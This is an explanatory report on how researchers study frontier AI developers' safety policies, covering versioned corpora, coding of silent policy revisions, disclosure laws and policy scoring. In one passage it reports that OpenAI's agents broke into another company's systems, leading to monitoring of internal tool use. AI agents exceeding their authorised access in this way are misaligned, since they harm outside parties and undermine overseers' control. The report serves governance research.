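# Empirical methods for studying how frontier AI developers set and revise their safety policies

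## Safety policies, the decisions behind them and what outsiders can see

A frontier AI developer trains AI models that are among the most capable available at the time. Twelve of these companies publish a safety policy, a standing document on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with building a biological weapon, large cyberattacks, or a model escaping human control. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. Anyone can read these policies, but outsiders seldom see how a company writes its policy, why it changes it, or whether its staff follow it. Researchers in this field try to find that out.

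### What a safety policy contains

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy in September of that year. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish their own policies; four more signed later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Naver and Magic published theirs in summer 2024. The other seven policies all appeared in February 2025, according to the dated list of versions in Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026).

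METR counted twelve developers with published safety policies in December 2025, and Zhu's corpus of September 2026 has the same twelve: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. An older list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had published nothing (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) and two, IBM and Samsung, that had published something other than a safety policy. Under European rules, described below, some developers send a policy to a regulator, so there may be unpublished policies that these counts leave out.

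The twelve policies differ a good deal, but most have the same basic parts. The developer names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger safeguards. It promises evaluations to test whether a model has reached a threshold, and usually specifies when they will happen (during training, before release or after release). It also lists safeguards, some to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and others to limit what users can get the released model to do. Many policies add a last resort in case the safeguards are not ready, and METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve. Finally, someone has to decide whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

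Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe the core of these policies as an if-then pair. If a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of control must reach a matching level, and if it cannot, the developer should pause. For example, under Meta's current policy, of April 2026, if tests run before any safeguards are applied suggest that a model has crossed the "high" risk threshold, Meta will not release it outside the company unless strong additional evidence indicates that the safeguards withstand attack and bring the risk down to "moderate" or lower. Meta's changelog shows that the measure for this threshold changed from "Do not release" in the previous version to "Deploy with mitigations".

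Whether evidence is "strong" is a judgement, so it matters who makes it, and the policies are vaguest about this. Stelling and colleagues, who scored all twelve policies, found it unclear in most of them who holds the final decision or a veto. Companies have since published fuller versions, yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that some lacked clear decision authority. Revision can also make a policy vaguer on this point. Zhu records a case in which an "appropriate governance function" replaced three named councils. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post, OpenAI says that its determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The post identifies these bodies, but the word "may" leaves open which determinations reach them.

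### Text, decision and practice

People use "policy" to mean three things. The text is a particular version of the published document. The decision is what happened inside the company to produce that text, including the drafts, the objections, and the person or body that approved it. The practice is what staff do with models while the text is in force. Good evidence about one can be poor evidence about the others, and much of the confusion in public argument about AI companies comes from failing to distinguish them.

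Outsiders know more about what changed in Anthropic's policy revision of February 2026 than about how the company decided on it. Both versions are public, and Zhu compares them. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model in training came to match one that required a higher security standard than the company had in place. In the passage of version 3.0 that Zhu identifies as the successor, Anthropic promises delay as needed where it has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic also published a long explanation of the decision, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Holden Karnofsky argued for the changes and that he was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. An advocate's public case is decent evidence of which arguments were circulating but weaker evidence of which one prevailed.

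In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Drawing on it, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety first. The February text alone gave readers little reason to expect this, while someone who knew only of the delay might suppose that the old promise to pause still stood.

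A company's practice can also change before its written policy does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its agents had broken into another company's systems the month before. In November, OpenAI said it had meanwhile restructured its research systems to cut frontier training off from the live internet and was monitoring every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. Because this is the company's own account, a researcher should record it as an unverified claim about practice.

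Each of the three objects is involved in three processes. Setting a policy means adopting its first version, revising it means replacing the current version, and enforcing it means applying it to an actual model, including when that would delay a release. The table shows what an outsider might observe for each combination of object and process. In the table, "revision account" means what the developer publishes about a revision (a changelog, an announcement, or a redline, which is a copy of the new text with every change marked).

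| | Text | Decision | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | First published version, its date and thresholds | The announcement, and any approving body it names | Tests and safeguards the company reported before it had a policy |
| Revising | Differences between saved versions | The revision account; the justification that California requires; public argument by staff | Whether testing or release habits shifted before or after the wording did |
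| Enforcing | Clauses on who checks compliance and how staff report a breach | Announced rulings that a model has reached a threshold; announced pauses | Reports published with models, outside evaluators' findings, incidents |

The decision column has the least evidence, and nearly all of it consists of statements that companies wrote for publication after the event. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of 1 September 2026, reported that its model Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first time OpenAI had placed a model at that level. At "Critical", the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards even while a model is still in development, so this was a public example of an if-then commitment taking effect. But a company has much less reason to announce that a model fell just short of a threshold, or that two senior people disagreed about it, so announced rulings are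 a skewed sample of all rulings.

Outsiders occasionally have better evidence of a company's practice than its own account. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risk from AI agents working inside those companies. The pilot did not set out to assess whether each company was following its policy. METR's assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March, and Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its safety policy on 24 February, so anyone comparing Anthropic's conduct in that window with its policy has to know whether the evidence dates from before or after the change.

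### Why outsiders see so little

Secrecy is only one of at least five causes of these gaps, and fixing one does little to fix the others.

Trade secrecy is the most familiar reason for withholding information. A company holds back details of its training methods or testing because a rival could use them. A regulator, auditor or outside evaluator can address this by reading the hidden material in confidence and telling the public whether it changes the conclusions. METR says in its report that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing further that was important to the report's conclusions. The reliability of this statement depends on METR's independence and access, but it is still much more informative than a redacted page alone.

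Developers also redact text for security reasons, but the harm from disclosure is of a different kind. A description of how a safeguard works may help an attacker harm people outside the company, so stronger rights of public access would be a poor remedy. Giving vetted readers access helps, and so does delayed disclosure, because the reason for withholding a flaw lapses once the company has fixed it. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* allows redaction on both grounds, as well as for public safety and national security. A developer that redacts must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the concern behind it allows, and must keep the full text for five years. A court or an inquiry may therefore be able to read in 2030 text that was withheld from outsiders in 2026. Researchers would do well to record the stated ground for every redaction.

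A former employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement may be unable to discuss a meeting even after the company has published its outcome. They can speak if the company releases them from the agreement or the law protects the disclosure. Otherwise, the researcher can keep to questions that the agreement does not cover, though identifying them usually requires a lawyer.

Some decisions are never written down, such as when two executives settle something in a corridor, so there is no file to redact, leak or subpoena. A researcher who mistakes this for concealment can waste months requesting records that don't exist. The only evidence is the memory of the people who were there, which fades, so it is best to interview them early. For future decisions, a duty to keep minutes would help more than a duty to publish reasons, because a company can compose its reasons afterwards.

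The last cause affects even documents that were once public. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with different text at the same web address or under the same version label, without a new identifier. Most of the differences are trivial, such as a misspelt surname or a hyperlink. But Meta replaced version 1.1 of its policy with another version 1.1 that omitted a few words, which removed models that merely match the frontier from the policy's scope. A citation to "version 1.1" is therefore not enough to establish which models the policy covered.

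Earlier versions of documents can also disappear from public view. The changelog for a second Anthropic document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, describes four versions, but Zhu could find only the newest on the portal that hosts the framework. Readers can see what changes Anthropic reports but cannot check them. Anthropic does keep a public archive of its former safety goals in their original wording, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It includes a goal on testing Anthropic's own safeguards, which the company set in February 2026 and marked complete on 6 October.

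Researchers don't need anyone's permission to guard against policy documents being changed or removed. They can save each file on the day it appears, along with its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that will almost certainly change if even one character changes. Zhu did this for the whole corpus, taking fourteen of the files from the Internet Archive. Most of the work is already done for Anthropic's main policy, because METR's *Published company policies* links to all nine numbered versions, from 1.0 to 3.4.

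### What the law makes developers disclose

Two legal regimes now deal directly with revisions to safety policies. One is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its duties on revision apply only to "large" frontier developers. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these are companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

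A large developer must publish its policy, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified policy and a justification within thirty days. The law does not define the term, as DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, points out, so the developer initially decides for itself whether a change is big enough to count. Developers will surely misjudge some changes. The thirty-day limit also means that a new rule could govern work inside the company for some weeks before anyone outside can read it.

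A justification must give the reason for a modification, but it need not list the commitments that changed. Developers do not reliably volunteer such a list. By Zhu's stricter count, their accounts of revisions do not identify 64 per cent of material changes. California also requires developers to publish the full modified text, so anyone who kept the old version can compare the two and find the changes.

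Two further provisions give the published policy some legal force. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its own policy, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can also be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its policy, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

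In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have duties under the EU AI Act, and signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is one way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories must assess their policy at least every twelve months, attach to each update a changelog stating how and why the policy changed, and give the update to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, within five business days. On paper, the Code is the better instrument for studying revisions, because its deadline is shorter and an account of how a policy changed is closer to a list of changes than an account of why it changed.

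Not all of these disclosures are public. According to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, California requires developers to publish reports on their websites, while the comparable European disclosures go directly to regulators. The public sees a changelog only if the developer chooses to publish one. Meta and Microsoft both did in 2026, but an entry can contain little detail. Microsoft's mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Comparing the policy texts shows that Microsoft went from discussing improvements every six months to doing so at least every twelve months.

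California also keeps some information from the public. A developer's policy, any modified version, the justification for the changes and a transparency report for each new frontier model are public. Large developers must use that report to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. But summaries of risk assessments for models used only internally go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The lack of public access to these summaries seriously limits research on enforcement, because the hardest decisions of 2026 were often about training and internal use, before any public release was expected.

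A researcher also has to work out which document the law applies to. Anthropic has both a Frontier Compliance Framework and the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, and Zhu reads the framework's clause on updates as drafted to track SB 53. OpenAI also added a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. A company's two documents may differ in content. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's compliance document is the weaker of the two and commits the company to nothing on internal deployment. This is an opponent's reading, but before accusing a company of revising a document without justification, a researcher should still check that the law requires a justification for that document.

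These duties may not last in their present form. In October 2026 thezvi discussed a leaked draft of a federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would have overridden much state law. In his November post, by contrast, Amodei favors more access for outsiders. Mathur reports that Amodei wants legislation to require, among other measures, risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or deploys it internally, and independent evaluators inside the companies with access much like an employee's. These evaluators could watch decisions being made, which outsiders can't do by reading a changelog or a justification.

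## Tracing what changed between versions of a policy

Comparing two versions of a safety policy is a sensible place for an outsider to start because it requires no inside access or cooperation from the company. It is still difficult, because the researcher has to confirm that the versions are consecutive and judge which changes in wording alter the company's commitments. To find out how open the company was about the revision, the researcher also has to check each of those changes against the company's own account of the revision. Zhu did all of this for the published safety policies and describes the work as the first systematic measurement of unannounced changes to them.

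### Building a versioned corpus

A corpus here means every version of a policy, stored so that others can check it. To list the versions, Zhu first checked the developers' policy pages and version histories, then their announcement posts, and then the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which keeps dated copies of web pages. Third-party trackers, such as METR's index of company policies, can suggest versions to look for, but Zhu accepted no version on a tracker's evidence alone. Zhu also did not treat a gap in the version numbers as evidence that a version had existed.

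Even a careful study's count of revisions needs checking. Zhu writes twice that Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but the correct figure is five of eight. The paper's own list of version pairs has eight for Anthropic, five of them with redlines. This matches Anthropic's policy page, which lists nine versions.

Zhu stored the original file for each version, along with a plain-text copy, a hash and a record of where the file came from. The manifest has 52 rows, 43 for policy files and 9 for companion documents, which are related documents that a company publishes alongside its policy. Three of the rows are for documents that Zhu knew about but could not retrieve. Listing missing documents is good practice because it keeps later readers from assuming that they never existed. To check the files, Zhu looked up nine passages that Stelling and colleagues had quoted with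 page numbers, and all nine matched.

When a developer no longer hosts an old version, the usual source is the Wayback Machine. People who study privacy policies have relied on it for years and know its faults. For *Privacy Policies over Time* (2021), Amos, Acar and colleagues used it to collect 1,071,488 English-language privacy policies from more than 130,000 websites, covering two decades. Their program took one archived copy of each website's homepage per half-year, looked for a link to a privacy policy, and fetched a copy of that policy from the same half-year. It retrieved a document for about a quarter of the 5.2 million homepages it started with.

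The yield looked low, so the team investigated why. In 45 per cent of cases the program had found no link to a policy. The team checked 100 of these homepages by hand, and only four had a link that the program had missed. Amos and colleagues used this check, and a similar one of homepages that the program had read as blank, to estimate that faults in the program explained a missing policy for only about 2 per cent of all the homepages. Most of the other homepages with a missing policy had no policy link, were in another language, or belonged to a site whose policy the Archive had not saved in that half-year.

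With only twelve companies to cover, a researcher can do this checking for every gap. The notes should distinguish evidence that a company had no earlier version from the absence of a copy in the Archive. A page may also have moved. *PolicyLR* (2024), a paper on a system for checking privacy policies for consistency, reports that several of the policies' current web addresses did not exist before 2018, so the earlier texts had to be found by opening old copies of the companies' homepages and following the links by hand.

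Researchers also need to check the dates of archived copies. The Archive sometimes returns a copy from a different date than the one requested, and Amos and colleagues discarded such copies. They also left a policy out of their count of updates if the copy from the previous half-year was missing, because they couldn't tell when the change had happened. A single archived copy proves only that a text was online by a certain day, but two differing copies made close together can narrow down when it changed. Zhu has copies of version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy from 1 and 2 April 2025 that differ by one line in the table of contents, so the first must have been replaced between those two captures.

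Language can also distort a comparison. Zhu compared Naver's 2026 policy with an English summary page from 2024, so some commitments that look new may have been left out of the summary.

A new hash shows that a file has changed, but the policy in it may be the same. Microsoft replaced its first version within three weeks because the original had broken words, such as "lor" for "low or". The text that Zhu extracted from OpenAI's version 2 contained one claim twice because the PDF had a duplicate layer of text, a fault that OpenAI's replacement file does not have. Researchers therefore have to compare the extracted texts and then check the pages themselves before recording a change. Of the nine files that developers replaced without changing the label, only Meta's has changes that Zhu considers material. Meta narrowed the range of models that its policy covered and replaced "a catastrophic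 outcome" with "a threat scenario" as the trigger for withholding a model.

Companion documents belong in the corpus because a commitment that disappears from a safety policy may have moved to another document. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included plans for auditing the company's security, with independent validation of risk assessments, sample-based audits of controls and periodic testing by outside experts. Version 3.0 has no such passage. Zhu first coded the commitment as removed and later as relocated, because Anthropic states in its Frontier Compliance Framework that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". This is a much weaker commitment, and it comes from the framework's July 2026 text. Earlier texts are no longer public, so outsiders cannot check whether the statement was there in February, when Anthropic revised its policy. OpenAI published its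 Frontier Governance Framework thirteen months after version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, too late for it to explain what version 2 left out, so Zhu did not search it for commitments that version 2 had dropped.

A corpus like this goes out of date with the next revision, so someone has to watch for changes. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, runs a dashboard called the AI Policy Watchtower. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the dashboard tracks both changes to the companies' safety policies and violations of them. The group also watches pages that a collection of numbered versions would leave out. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* credits the group with noticing that several pledges from 2023 had disappeared from Anthropic's transparency hub, apparently without notice.

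The Watchtower is a very good source of cases but a poor basis for estimating rates, because nobody knows how many edits it misses and, as Zhu points out, it has no defined measure and no test of reliability. Its operators also campaign for stricter rules, so a researcher should take the dated edits from the dashboard but judge independently whether each edit broke a promise.

Some policies can change without any document changing. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that tracks refusals by OpenAI and DeepSeek models across more than 400 social issues. They report that it can detect policy changes that the companies never announced. These policies cover content, and nobody has shown that the method works for safeguards against severe risks, where the relevant behaviour is harder for an outsider to test.

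### From changed words to changed commitments

Amos and colleagues counted a privacy policy as significantly updated if the text of two consecutive copies was at most 95 per cent similar. This rule is reasonable for a million documents, and it picked up a burst of rewriting in 2018, when the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect. But it would miss some of the most important changes to safety policies, such as Meta's few deleted words or Microsoft's switch from six months to twelve. It would also count a policy as significantly updated if a company rearranged the whole document without changing any obligation.

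For this reason Zhu counts commitments. A sentence qualifies if its grammatical subject is the developer, or a named role inside it, and its verb expresses a commitment of any strength from "must" to "may". Present-tense descriptions of practice also count, at full strength, because "we test every model before release" reads as a standing promise in a policy document. Zhu excludes definitions, descriptions of risks, other parties' duties and reports of past tests. The method is content analysis, the systematic sorting of passages into categories under written rules. Zhu cites Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote a standard textbook on it, as saying that the choice of unit affects the results more than any other decision and is the hardest to detect in them afterwards.

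The coder then compares each pair of consecutive versions. For every commitment in the old version, the coder looks for the passage in the new one that governs the same thing, even if the company has moved or reworded it, and then checks the new version for commitments that have no predecessor. The coder labels each commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. If a commitment became stricter in one respect and looser in another, the coder labels it as weakened and flags it as mixed.

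A change is material if it alters at least one of six dimensions: the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, the actor involved, the strength of the obligation, what the developer will disclose, or the consequence that follows from a result. Zhu ranks the strength of an obligation by its wording. "Must", "will" and present-tense descriptions of practice are strongest, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "could", and finally recommendations. If a policy introduces a list with "including", every item counts as part of the commitment, so dropping one is material. Items introduced with "for example" or "e.g." are only illustrations.

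These rules still leave much to the coder's judgement, as Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research shows. Version 2.0 of the policy required AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", and version 3.0 required it to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Zhu codes this as a weakening because version 3.0 dropped the number. But "2x" came after "e.g.", so a coder who applied the rule for lists strictly might treat it as an illustration and its removal as no change. The same code seems better justified by the removal of the fixed 2020-2024 baseline.

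Zhu's note leaves out another change to the sentence. The old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, and the new one covers only a model that "has been used" to do so. Read literally, the new threshold excludes a model that could speed up research but that nobody has yet used for that, while the old one included it. This may well be the largest of the three changes, all of which are in a single row of the coding sheet.

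### Announced, partially announced or silent

For each material change, the coder then asks whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the coder labels the change "announced". If the account mentions the commitment, or the class of commitments it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change, the coder labels it "partially announced". The change to DeepMind's research threshold gets this label because the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of capability levels. If an account exists but does not identify the change even as part of a class, the coder labels the change "silent".

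All of this depends on what counts as a developer's account of a revision. Zhu accepts anything the developer published about the revision, but excludes what employees write in a personal capacity. Companies publish these accounts in several forms. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it explained its reasons for the changes in prose, which Zhu calls a narrative account. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a changelog at the back, arranged by version and date, and there is also a redline.

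In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define its fourth tier of safeguards by the time its models reached the third, and that the version history on its website did not flag the removal of this promise. A clarification later added to the article notes that a redline linked from the same page does discuss the change. Someone who read only the version history would therefore call the change silent. To avoid such inconsistencies, researchers need to decide which documents count as a developer's account of a change before they start coding.

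Zhu's silent revision rate comes in two forms, depending on how partially announced changes count:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

In April 2025, for example, OpenAI replaced the December 2023 Beta version of its Preparedness Framework with version 2. Zhu found 41 commitments in the Beta version. OpenAI weakened, removed or relocated 30 of them, strengthened two and left nine materially unchanged. It also added ten new ones, for a total of 42 material changes. Judging by its changelog of twelve numbered items and its announcement, OpenAI announced 18 of these changes, partially announced 14 and did not mention 10. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partially announced ones, is 24/42, or 0.57. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 10/42, or 0.24.

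Some of those changes are easy to find in the changelog. Item 11, for example, covers a provision that OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. The changelog omits a new footnote under which models derived from one below the "High" threshold, for instance by fine-tuning, will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The Beta version also contained a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" to OpenAI's models. Version 2 keeps only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI's account does not mention the difference.

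### How much revision goes unannounced

Zhu traced twelve pairs of versions, which yielded 710 commitment instances. Four of the pairs are from xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions. The other eight contain 392 material changes. Of these, 252 (64 per cent) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30 per cent) on the lenient one.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
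|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Changelog | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Changelog | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Changelog | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Changelog | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
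| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | Changelog | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| All eight | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to more than 14,000 words, but on the strict reading it still leaves 58 of 86 changes unidentified, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Narrative accounts left 70 per cent of changes unidentified, compared with 61 per cent for changelogs. To see whether chance could explain the gap, Zhu took all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight pairs "narrative" and found that 13 per cent of them gave a difference at least as large. There is therefore little reason to believe that the form of the account matters.

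Zhu puts more weight on the number of separate items in the account. Across the eight pairs, that number has a rank correlation of −0.58 with the strict rate, so accounts with more items tended to omit less. With only eight pairs, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. It also shrinks to −0.13 when items are counted per material change, which seems the fairer comparison because a large revision needs a longer list. There is a good case for requiring companies to list every change, but it has to be based on what such a list would contain, not on this correlation.

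Seventy-five per cent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. (Zhu gives this as 230 of 306, though the counts for the individual pairs add up to 307, which gives the same percentage.) The share is this high partly because mixed changes count as weakenings, and without them it is 70 per cent. DeepMind's revision from 3.0 to 3.1 and Meta's from 1.1 to 2 each had more strengthenings than weakenings. A count of this kind also treats every commitment as equal, so dropping the promise to pause adds as much to the total as trimming a reporting duty.

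Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in October 2024, before the better-known retreat in February 2026. Version 1.0 of its policy committed the company to pausing or delaying whenever its ability to build models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Under version 2.0, if a model needed the third tier of safeguards before they were ready, Anthropic would instead "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

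On the strict reading, weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings, at 70 per cent (130 of 187) against 52 per cent (28 of 54). Explanations differ on whether anyone intended this. The finding is less secure than these percentages suggest, because the gap nearly disappears on the lenient reading, at 33 against 30 per cent. Companies seem about equally likely to leave out weakenings and strengthenings altogether, but they more often mention weakenings in general terms that do not give the direction of the change.

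The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first appears. Zhu reports a p-value of 0.022 from Fisher's exact test, which treats all the changes as independent, but also warns that such a test overstates precision because changes within one revision are related. Comparing whole revisions avoids this problem. In seven of the eight revisions, weakenings were made more quietly than strengthenings. If either result were equally likely in each revision, seven or more would go this way about 3.5 per cent of the time. That is still some evidence, but OpenAI's revision contributes only two strengthenings, and in Anthropic's largest revision the rates are 77 per cent for weakenings and 75 per cent for strengthenings, of which there were only four.

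### Weak points of the measure

The denominator depends on how finely the coder divides the text. Suppose a company rewrites one paragraph containing three commitments and describes the rewrite in a single vague line. A coder records one change that is not fully announced if they treat the paragraph as one commitment, and three if they split it. Zhu also grouped the changes by section, which gave 170 units. If one announced change is enough to make a whole section count as announced, the strict rate falls to 49 per cent. If a section counts as silent when more than half of its changes are, the rate is 58 per cent. A researcher who cites the 64 per cent should say that it is a share of commitments. The section figures are more useful to someone who wants to know which parts of the document to reread.

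The silent revision rate can be calculated only for companies that publish an account of their changes. xAI published none, so it has no rate, even though its readers learn less than any other company's. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the overall strict rate from 64 to 71 per cent. A ranking based on the published rate would reward companies for publishing no account, so anyone using the measure to rank companies should report missing accounts as a separate category.

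The pooled figure also excludes the five revisions that Anthropic redlined, but for the opposite reason. Zhu assigns them a rate of silent changes of zero by construction, because a redline marks every textual change. As a check, Zhu compared versions 3.0 and 3.1 commitment by commitment. Of 61 commitments, four had become weaker and one was new, and the redline shows all five changes. On the strict reading, two of the five would count as silent for a reader who had only the changelog and the version history.

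But "visible" is a less strict standard than the one applied to other accounts, which counts a change as announced only if the reader learns its direction. Nothing Anthropic published states the direction of two of these five changes. By that standard, the redlined revision would score 0.4 on the strict reading. The redline also marks fifteen passages without identifying the six that are purely editorial. A redline is still the best account available to a researcher with time to read it.

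Two other revisions are missing from the rates: Anthropic's from version 2.0 to 2.1 and DeepMind's from 1.0 to 2.0. The reasons for leaving out the others don't apply to these two, since neither has a redline and Zhu traced neither. The corpus contains every public version that could be found, but the rates come from only eight of the ten revisions that have an account other than a redline.

Two coders who apply the same rules independently should mostly reach the same answers. If they don't, the rules or the categories are unclear. Krippendorff's alpha measures this agreement. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff sets 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

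Agreement between coders depends a good deal on what they are asked to decide. Amos and colleagues had two researchers sort 100 documents into privacy policies and other texts, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93. Deciding whether a vague changelog entry identifies a particular change is much harder.

Zhu used language models for most of this work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 helped with the first pass over all 710 rows. It had to quote the exact passages from both versions for each row, and Zhu then verified that every quotation appeared in the source. This check guards against invented text, but a model can quote a passage accurately and still misjudge it. Zhu reviewed 244 rows individually and ran the model three more times on all of them without showing it the earlier codes.

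The re-runs agreed well with one another but less well with Zhu's codes, because they used "partially announced" far more freely. Zhu went back to the 249 rows where any run disagreed with one of the codes, had fresh copies of the model code them again blind, and settled the remaining disputes against the texts. The strict rate moved only from 0.67 to 0.64, but the lenient rate fell from 0.53 to 0.30, even though the texts and accounts were the same. Zhu also revised some judgements about whether and how a commitment had changed, but the most common correction, made to 84 rows, was from silent to partially announced. The lenient rate is clearly more sensitive to coding judgements, so a different lenient rate in a later study would not necessarily mean that company behaviour had changed.

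Agreement between the re-runs and the final codes also rose, from about 0.70 to 0.85 across all rows. This increase is less reassuring than it might seem, because Zhu had revised exactly the rows on which the re-runs disagreed.

The better test had two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, code a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material (0.94 and 1.00) and on its outcome (0.92 for both). On whether it was announced, partially announced or silent, agreement was only 0.59 and 0.60, below Krippendorff's minimum, though this comparison covers just 33 commitments and the true level might be much higher or lower. The two models agreed with each other at 0.79, which suggests that they read the rules differently from Zhu. The strict rate for the sample was 0.52 and 0.55 when Zhu recalculated it from the models' codes, against 0.58 from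 the paper's own codes. Changing the coder therefore shifts the overall rate by a few points, but the code for any single commitment is less reliable, so accusing a company of hiding a particular change requires reading the passages first.

Zhu was the only human coder. Zhu also wrote the coding rules, held the hypothesis and settled disagreements, and the paper lists this as its most serious limitation. Agreement among models from one family is weak evidence that their coding is correct, since they may make the same mistakes.

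Anthropic makes all of these models, and its two traced revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. The totals show no obvious favouritism. The strict rate is 62 per cent for Anthropic and 66 per cent for the other companies combined, a gap that real differences between their changelogs could easily produce. But if every Claude model read Anthropic's documents leniently, the totals would not show it, because there are no independent codes to compare them with. Zhu has published the fifty-commitment sample with its instructions, so two people who do not know the hypothesis could code it, as could a model from another company. Because only 33 commitments bear on announcement, it would help to draw a larger sample from that part of the coding sheet.

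## Comparing what developers promise with what they do

Once researchers have a reliable record of what a company has promised, they usually want to know how much the promises amount to and whether the company keeps them. The two questions are easy to confuse because researchers answer both by checking documents against a list of criteria, and both produce a percentage or a grade. Scoring a policy measures how much the company has committed to on paper, while checking conduct means taking a commitment as given and looking for evidence that the company fulfilled it. A company could score well on policy and badly on conduct by promising a great deal and ignoring it, or the reverse by promising almost nothing and doing it.

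### Scoring what a company promises

The simplest way to assess a policy is to record which elements it contains. METR did this in December 2025 for nine elements across the twelve published policies. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights and nine set capability thresholds. Only seven include plans to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Without this step, a dangerous model can look harmless. Anyone can check the count against the documents, but it treats a detailed procedure and a vague sentence as equal.

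In a study at SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues tried to measure strength as well as presence. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and applied each to all twelve policies, producing 780 scores. With each score they published the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. They left out research papers and model cards (the reports that companies publish with their models) because these may describe something a company did only once.

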